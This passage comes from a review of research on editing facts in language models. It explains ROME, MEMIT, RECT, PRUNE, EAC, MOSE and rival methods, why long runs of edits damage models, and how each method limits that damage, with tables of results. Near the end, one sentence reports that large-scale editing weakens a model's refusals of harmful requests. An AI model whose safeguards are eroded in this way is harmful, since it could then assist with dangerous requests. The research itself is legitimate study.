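Their explanation is that these methods compute the key from the subject alone. They measured the similarity between the keys of two edits to the same subject in GPT-J and found it close to 1, the maximum. Suppose ROME first stores a player's new team by changing the matrix W so that Wk = v₁, where k is the player's key. If it then stores a new nationality under the same key, Wk becomes v₂, and any part of the first fact that isn't also in v₂ is lost. Editing both facts at once doesn't avoid the conflict, since no matrix can map one key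 to two values. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, independently found that MEMIT gets much worse when a batch contains several edits to one subject.

Shared keys may not be the whole explanation. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) found that a fact's vulnerability also depends on how similar the relations are and how densely the objects cluster inside the model.

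*SetKE*, a 2025 conference paper by Wei, Yu and colleagues, returns to questions with several right answers. Their example is the Roman Empire, which existed in both Europe and Asia. An edit that changes Europe to Africa may also change Asia to Africa. ROME's efficacy was 74.32% on 500 facts that overlap with others and 99.60% on 500 ordinary facts. This supports Ma's result less than it seems to, because the dataset contains only 315 facts that share both subject and relation with another, so at least some of the 500 must overlap in other ways. Their remedy edits all the answers to a question as a set, whereas APP adds one answer and protects the rest.

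### From nearby facts to general abilities

In *Model Editing Can Hurt General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), with Ma as third author, tested whether editing facts in a model also harms its general abilities. The first version covered four editing methods (KN, MEND, ROME and MEMIT) on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-1 (7B). The version published at EMNLP, *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, added LLaMA-2 (7B) and a remedy.

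Gu and colleagues edited the models with facts from a question-answering dataset, then tested them on eight kinds of task: mathematical reasoning, judging whether one sentence follows from another, two kinds of question answering, choosing the next line of a dialogue, summarizing, finding names and classifying sentiment. They varied the number of successive edits and the number of facts in each edit.

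In the most dramatic result, a single edit with KN reduced LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero. With ROME, scores fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated. Putting more facts into one edit usually made MEND and MEMIT more harmful.

Gu and colleagues concluded that editing inevitably hurts general abilities. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by a group based mainly in Guangzhou, examines the effect in more detail. The group applied up to 1,000 edits one after another and published exact scores. The table shows LLaMA-2 (7B)'s percentage scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The unedited model scored 45.87%, and guessing would give about 25%.

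| Editor | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 45.72 | 27.01 | 0.07 | – | – |
| MEMIT | 45.73 | 45.70 | 44.28 | 0 | 0 |
| PMET | 45.93 | 45.88 | 45.93 | 45.63 | 45.72 |
| MEND | 45.73 | 45.86 | 45.81 | 45.77 | 45.71 |
| KN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A score of zero on a multiple-choice test means the model no longer gives usable answers. Li and colleagues call this the "muting effect". In a separate trial with 10,000 edits, the models responded to any input with either no text or random characters.

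Both groups found that long runs of edits can ruin a model. But in Li and colleagues' results, a few edits with most methods did almost no harm on these tests. The immediate collapse KN caused was unusual, and it didn't happen to every model. After ten KN edits, Mistral (7B) still scored 62.34% on MMLU, almost exactly its score before editing.

The two groups' results differ most on MEND. Gu and colleagues found that it did increasing harm, while in Li and colleagues' tables it did almost none, even after 1,000 edits. Li and colleagues' text contradicts these tables by listing MEND among the methods that degrade. Different datasets and batch sizes may explain the disagreement between the groups. Li and colleagues focused on general abilities, not on whether the edited facts held, so a steady MMLU score could mean that a method edits precisely or that its edits have little lasting effect.

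Two of their other conclusions also need caution. They write that larger models suffer fewer side effects, but after ten ROME edits the 12-billion-weight version of Pythia fell from 26.21% to 2.63% on MMLU, while the one-billion-weight version stayed at about 25.5%. They also conclude that dozens of edits can make a model less safe. After 50 ROME edits, the chat version of LLaMA-2 fell from 30.23% to 24.97% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods. But after 100 edits it was back at 29.74%, even though by then it could barely answer an MMLU question, so these TruthfulQA scores are weak evidence about safety.

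Duan and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, stayed about the same whether or not a fixed number of edits shared subjects. This doesn't contradict the other two studies, because Duan and colleagues varied how the edits were distributed, not how many there were. Their result suggests that edits to one subject can overwrite each other without increasing the general damage to the model.

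All these models date from 2019 to 2023, so the exact scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### RECT, which discards part of each change

Gu and colleagues attribute the falling scores to overfitting, in which edits change the weights so much that the model adapts too closely to the edited facts at the expense of everything else. They found that the weights moved further from their original values as the number of edits grew. This doesn't prove their explanation, because anything that builds up with each edit would also coincide with falling scores. They therefore tested what happens if an editor makes only part of its change.

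Their method, RECT (short for "relative change in weight"), first lets an editor such as ROME compute its full change ΔW. It then compares each entry with the weight it would alter:

δᵢⱼ = |ΔWᵢⱼ / Wᵢⱼ|.

RECT keeps a chosen percentage of the entries, those with the highest δ, and sets the rest to zero. Here is the rule applied to one row of four made-up weights, keeping half of the changes.

| Original weight | Planned change | Relative change | Change RECT makes |
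|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.20 | 40% | +0.20 |
| −2.00 | +0.10 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.20 | −0.10 | 50% | −0.10 |
| 0.50 | +0.05 | 10% | 0 |

The second and third changes are equally large, but RECT keeps only the third, because it alters a much smaller weight. RECT keeps the largest relative changes on the assumption that they carry most of the new fact, while the many smaller ones mainly add to the overfitting.

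However, the edit is no longer exact. If the subject's key is (2, 1, −1, 0.5), the full change raises this row's output by 0.625, while RECT raises it by only 0.5. The model can still give the new answer, which only needs a higher probability than the alternatives. In Gu and colleagues' tests, RECT kept more than 94% of the editing performance and clearly reduced the harm to other tasks. This supports the view that much of each weight change is unnecessary. But each edit with RECT still changes some weights, so the damage can continue to build up.

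## 2024 to 2026: many edits in a row, and work on web agents

Facts go out of date, so a model in everyday use would constantly need new edits on top of earlier ones. This is called sequential editing. It is the case that matters most in practice and the one where editing fails most badly, because damage too small to notice after one edit can ruin a model after a few hundred.

Gu and colleagues had measured this decline and tried to slow it with RECT, but they had no mathematical explanation for it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation and a remedy, PRUNE, in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, published at the 2025 ICLR conference. They tested a model only after its last edit, when it should still recall every edited fact. Earlier studies used an easier test, checking each fact right after its own edit.

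### Why the 201st edit may do more harm than the first

A square matrix stretches some vectors more than others. Its largest singular value, σmax, is the most it stretches any vector, and its smallest, σmin, is the least. The condition number is the ratio of the two:

κ = σmax / σmin.

To connect this number to stored knowledge, Ma and colleagues start with a key k for which the matrix W returns the value v. After an unrelated edit adds ΔW to W, the matrix no longer returns exactly v for k. They then ask how much k would have to change for the edited matrix to return v again. A larger change means the edit has disturbed the link between k and v more.

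Their general bound on this movement Δk has several terms, all of which grow with the condition number. For a square, invertible matrix it reduces to

‖Δk‖ / ‖k‖ ≤ κr / (1 − κr), with r = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖,

as long as κr is below 1. Suppose an edit changes the matrix by 1% of its size, so r = 0.01. With a condition number of 10, the key may have to move by up to about 11% of its length. With a condition number of 50, the limit is 100%. The same edit can therefore do much more harm to a matrix with a high condition number.

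Ma and colleagues found that editing LLaMA-2 (7B) with ROME, MEMIT or MEND rapidly raised the condition number. The smallest singular value of the edited matrix hardly changed, but the largest kept growing. The cause was the sum of the changes made by all the edits, whose largest singular value grew as follows:

| Editor | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
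| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |

This suggests that each edit makes the matrix more sensitive to the next, which would explain why abilities decline slowly at first and then collapse.

However, the formula only gives an upper limit on the damage. The actual damage may be far below that limit, so lowering the limit doesn't by itself prove that a model is damaged less. The condition number can also stay the same when a model is badly damaged. For example, rotating every output of W by 90 degrees would make all the stored values wrong without changing the condition number.

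### How PRUNE limits the change

PRUNE (Perturbation Restraint on Upper bouNd for Editing) works on top of an existing editor. The editor makes all its edits as usual, and PRUNE then adds up their changes and computes the singular values of the total. It leaves alone any that are no larger than σmax, the largest singular value of the original matrix. It replaces each larger one, σ̂, with

F(σ̂) = log_α(σ̂) − log_α(σmax) + σmax.

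Because a logarithm grows slowly, even a huge singular value ends up not far above σmax. The setting α controls how strongly PRUNE shrinks these values, with a higher α shrinking them more. Ma and colleagues set α between 1.2 and e (about 2.72). PRUNE then rebuilds the total change and adds it to the original W. Shrinking the singular values of the edited matrix directly would be simpler but would also damage what W held before the edits.

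In a small example with diagonal matrices, the singular values are just the diagonal entries. Take α = e.

| Matrix | Diagonal entries | Condition number |
|---|---|---|
| Original W | 4, 1 | 4 |
| Total change from all edits | 12, 1 | – |
| Edited matrix | 16, 2 | 8 |
| Edited matrix with PRUNE | 9.1, 2 | 4.55 |

The entry 12 is above 4, so PRUNE replaces it with ln(12) − ln(4) + 4, or about 5.1. The entry 1 stays as it is. The condition number falls from 8 to 4.55, close to its value before editing.

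This also weakens the edits, which were supposed to send the key (1, 0) to (16, 0) and now send it to (9.1, 0). Ma and colleagues argue that little is lost, because the largest singular values mostly hold redundant information. They imagine making the same edit N times, which would multiply its largest singular value by N without teaching the model anything new. The example is artificial, because ROME would have almost nothing left to change after the first edit. Experiments are needed to show whether real edits contain this much redundancy.

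### How well PRUNE worked

Ma and colleagues tested PRUNE with ROME, MEMIT and MEND on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-2 (7B) and LLaMA-3 (8B). They measured general abilities on four tasks: mathematical reasoning, summarizing, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They didn't test every combination; for example, they report no results for MEND on LLaMA-3.

On LLaMA-2, 100 MEMIT edits without PRUNE reduced the scores on all four tasks to nearly zero. With PRUNE, the scores stayed close to those of the unedited model. PRUNE helped MEND much less, delaying severe damage to the model from 10 edits to about 20. Larger size did not protect a model, since 300 MEMIT edits left GPT-2 XL's scores largely unchanged but reduced those of both LLaMA models, which are several times its size, to almost zero.

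The paper shows most of these results as graphs, but it gives exact percentages for a harder test in which ROME changed LLaMA-2's definitions of concepts instead of single facts.

| Measure | ROME, 20 edits | With PRUNE | ROME, 200 edits | With PRUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 75.13 | 89.38 | 0 | 72.9 |
| Summarizing | 11 | 14.34 | 4.62 | 10.55 |
| Answering questions | 6.50 | 23.37 | 0 | 22.22 |
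| Judging whether a sentence follows | 24.7 | 63.54 | 0 | 46.15 |
| Efficacy | 49.15 | 75.66 | 10.14 | 35.82 |
| Locality | 35.68 | 71.7 | 5.31 | 46.65 |

PRUNE clearly kept the model working, but after 200 edits the model had still lost almost two thirds of the new definitions. Its score of 46.15% on judging whether a sentence follows from another is no better than guessing, since the task is yes/no, and shows only that the model still gives usable answers. The 89% reasoning score is high for a small model from 2023, probably because the prompt includes a hint before it asks for the final number.

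In their main tests, Ma and colleagues applied PRUNE once, after the last edit. Applying it several times during the editing worked better. After 500 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, efficacy was 56.8% with one application and 84.6% with several.

These results support PRUNE more than they support the theory behind it, because the tests can't separate two effects of the method. PRUNE lowers the condition number, but it also makes the total change smaller, and a smaller change would probably do less harm regardless of the condition number.

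### From smaller changes to rotations

The group's next method dealt directly with the size of the edited weights. It appeared in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, Findings of NAACL 2025), with Ma as equal first author. The team measured the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL by its L1 norm, which is based on the absolute values of the weights. The norm grew by 317% over a run of ROME edits and by 61% with MEMIT, while ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%.

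Their method, EAC, reduces the value v that ROME stores for a new fact. It scores each entry of v by multiplying it by its gradient, which measures how much a small change to that entry would affect the model's success at giving the new answer. EAC keeps the entries with the highest scores, sets the others to zero, and retrains the rest with a penalty on large values. On GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3 (8B), it preserved over 70% of the models' general abilities. Those abilities still declined over long runs of edits, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that each edit continues to add some noise.

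PRUNE, RECT and EAC all limit a change that the editor adds to the matrix. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, replaced the addition with a multiplication. Hao-Xiang Xu, Ma and Ziqi Peng are equal first authors of the paper, which dates from January 2026 and carries that year's copyright line of the AAAI, an association that runs a large AI conference. The method, MOSE, turns W into RW, where R is an orthogonal matrix. Such a matrix can rotate or reflect vectors but can't change their lengths, and it satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix. It follows that

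(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW.

The singular values of W depend only on WᵀW, so they and the condition number stay the same after any number of edits.

As the 90-degree rotation shows, a steady condition number isn't enough to protect the model's existing knowledge. MOSE therefore chooses the R that minimizes the sum of two errors: how far RW moves the values of existing knowledge, and how far its outputs are from the new values for the edited facts. This is a known problem with an exact solution, which MOSE computes from a singular value decomposition.

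The restriction to rotations and reflections also means that MOSE can't always store a fact exactly, because they don't change a vector's length. In the 2×2 example used earlier for ROME, the edit had to change an output from (2, 1) to (4, 1), which is a longer vector. ROME can do this, but MOSE can only turn the old output to point in the new direction.

This seems to matter little in practice. After 4,000 edits to LLaMA-3 (8B), MOSE scored 98.87% for efficacy and 89.72% for locality on CounterFact. AlphaEdit, the best of the other methods, scored 90.18% and 78.31%, while ROME and MEMIT scored zero. Overall, Xu and colleagues report that MOSE improves sequential editing by 12.08% over existing methods and keeps 95.73% of general abilities. Each MOSE edit takes 18.6 seconds, compared with 12.1 for ROME.

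Part of this gain comes from how MOSE selects layers rather than from the orthogonal matrix. For each fact, MOSE chooses which layer to edit and also edits the two layers next to it. It performed clearly worse when Xu and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, as ROME does.

### What other groups found

Other researchers now often include PRUNE and RECT in their comparisons, and the results vary widely. The table gives efficacy on LLaMA-3 (8B), in percent, from three papers.

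| Tested by | Edits | Dataset | PRUNE | RECT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 4,000 | CounterFact | 78.86 | 56.88 | 90.18 |
| Cao and colleagues | 3,000 | CounterFact | 0 | 0 | 77.07 |
| Cao and colleagues | 3,000 | ZsRE | 0 | 0 | 94.49 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | 2,000 | CounterFact | 68.25 | 66.05 | 98.90 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | 2,000 | ZsRE | 24.77 | 86.05 | 94.47 |

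The results from Ma's group conflict most sharply with those of another team at USTC. In *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that PRUNE and RECT failed completely after 3,000 edits, while Ma's group found that models edited with either method still recalled more than half the facts after 4,000. Different scoring probably doesn't explain this. Cao and colleagues' zeros come from a strict measure, which requires the new answer to be the model's top output. The zeros for ROME and MEMIT in the MOSE paper suggest a strict measure there too, since a broken model would still get about half the items right if the new answer only had to beat the old one. The teams may have used different settings, such as applying PRUNE once rather than repeatedly, but that difference wouldn't explain the RECT results.

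*Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRUNE scored 86.15% on CounterFact and 0.15% on ZsRE with GPT-J. The scoring method helps to explain these results. The CounterFact score appears to use the lenient comparison with the old answer, so the model may have performed poorly on both datasets. MEMIT without PRUNE scored 98.55% on CounterFact and 94.91% on ZsRE, so PRUNE did worse than the editor it was supposed to improve.

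That comparison is somewhat unfair to PRUNE. Li and colleagues added facts in batches of 100, while Ma and colleagues had designed and tested PRUNE for one fact at a time. Li and colleagues also copied the scores for existing methods from the AlphaEdit paper instead of rerunning the tests, so their table doesn't independently confirm those scores. But they did run their own test of general abilities, and LLaMA-3 lost almost all of those abilities after 3,000 edits with PRUNE, RECT or MEMIT.

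Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way MEMIT works. MEMIT computes the change needed at the last of several layers and divides it among all of them, so the earlier layers get a poor approximation of the right change. Their alternative, BLUE, edits only the first and last of these layers and computes each change separately. With BLUE, PRUNE's score on ZsRE with GPT-J rose from 0.15% to 60.51%. They support their explanation with an upper bound of their own, but acknowledge that a growing bound doesn't necessarily mean a growing error, a caution that also applies to PRUNE.

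Cao and colleagues explain the failure of long runs of edits differently. Because the keys for different subjects overlap, a question about one subject also triggers small parts of the corrections for many others. If these parts point in similar directions, they add up and drown out the right answer. Cao and colleagues call this superimposed noise and found that efficacy dropped sharply once it passed a certain level. Their method, DeltaEdit, keeps new corrections at right angles to old ones. It reached 93.87% on CounterFact, compared with 77.07% for AlphaEdit.

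This account fits Ma's measurements quite well, because when many corrections point in similar directions and respond to similar keys, their sum has a large singular value. The two groups may be describing the same process, with Cao and colleagues closer to explaining its cause.

In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) also blame interference between edits. AlphaEdit needs directions that existing knowledge doesn't occupy, but real knowledge occupies all of them to some extent. AlphaEdit therefore treats the least-used directions as empty, so each edit slightly damages existing knowledge. BetaEdit adds a penalty for this damage and protects the keys of all earlier edits. It still worked after 10,000 edits, when existing editors had typically failed. Liu and colleagues also tested RECT, which reduced the total change to the weights but made the edits notably less effective.

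All three papers propose a rival method, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than those they want to beat. The same is true of Ma's group and MOSE. The exact rankings are therefore doubtful, but newer methods fairly clearly outperform PRUNE and RECT on long runs of edits.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic objection to all these scores in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. They edited a model to give English instead of French as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, then prompted it with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". It still answered "English". Scores for all nine methods they tested collapsed on such negated prompts, on all four datasets. Scores also fell significantly when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false.

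This is unsurprising for ROME, since a model that processes text from left to right computes the subject's key before it reaches "is not". The correction is therefore the same with or without the negation, and only later processing could distinguish the two cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that edits create a shortcut from the subject to the new answer. Keeping the condition number low wouldn't fix this, since it doesn't change what triggers the correction. Bingqing Liu, one of the paper's authors, was later the first author of *BetaEdit*.

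A June 2026 reproduction of AlphaEdit found that large-scale editing weakens a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### Papers outside editing

Ma's name also appears on 2025 papers about other subjects. Two of them, *WebCoT* and *Explore to Evolve*, are about web agents, which are language models that browse websites to carry out a task. *WebCoT* is about training these agents to reflect on their steps, weigh alternatives and backtrack when a path fails. *Explore to Evolve* introduces a dataset and a family of models, both called WebAggregator, for questions that require combining information from many web pages. A third paper applies distillation to reasoning in Mamba, a type of language model that doesn't use the attention mechanism found in most current models. The web-agent papers have a different group of co-authors from the editing papers, so the name alone doesn't prove that the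 same person worked on both.

The MOSE paper of January 2026 lists Ma at USTC and its speech and language research center, the latest affiliation on record.
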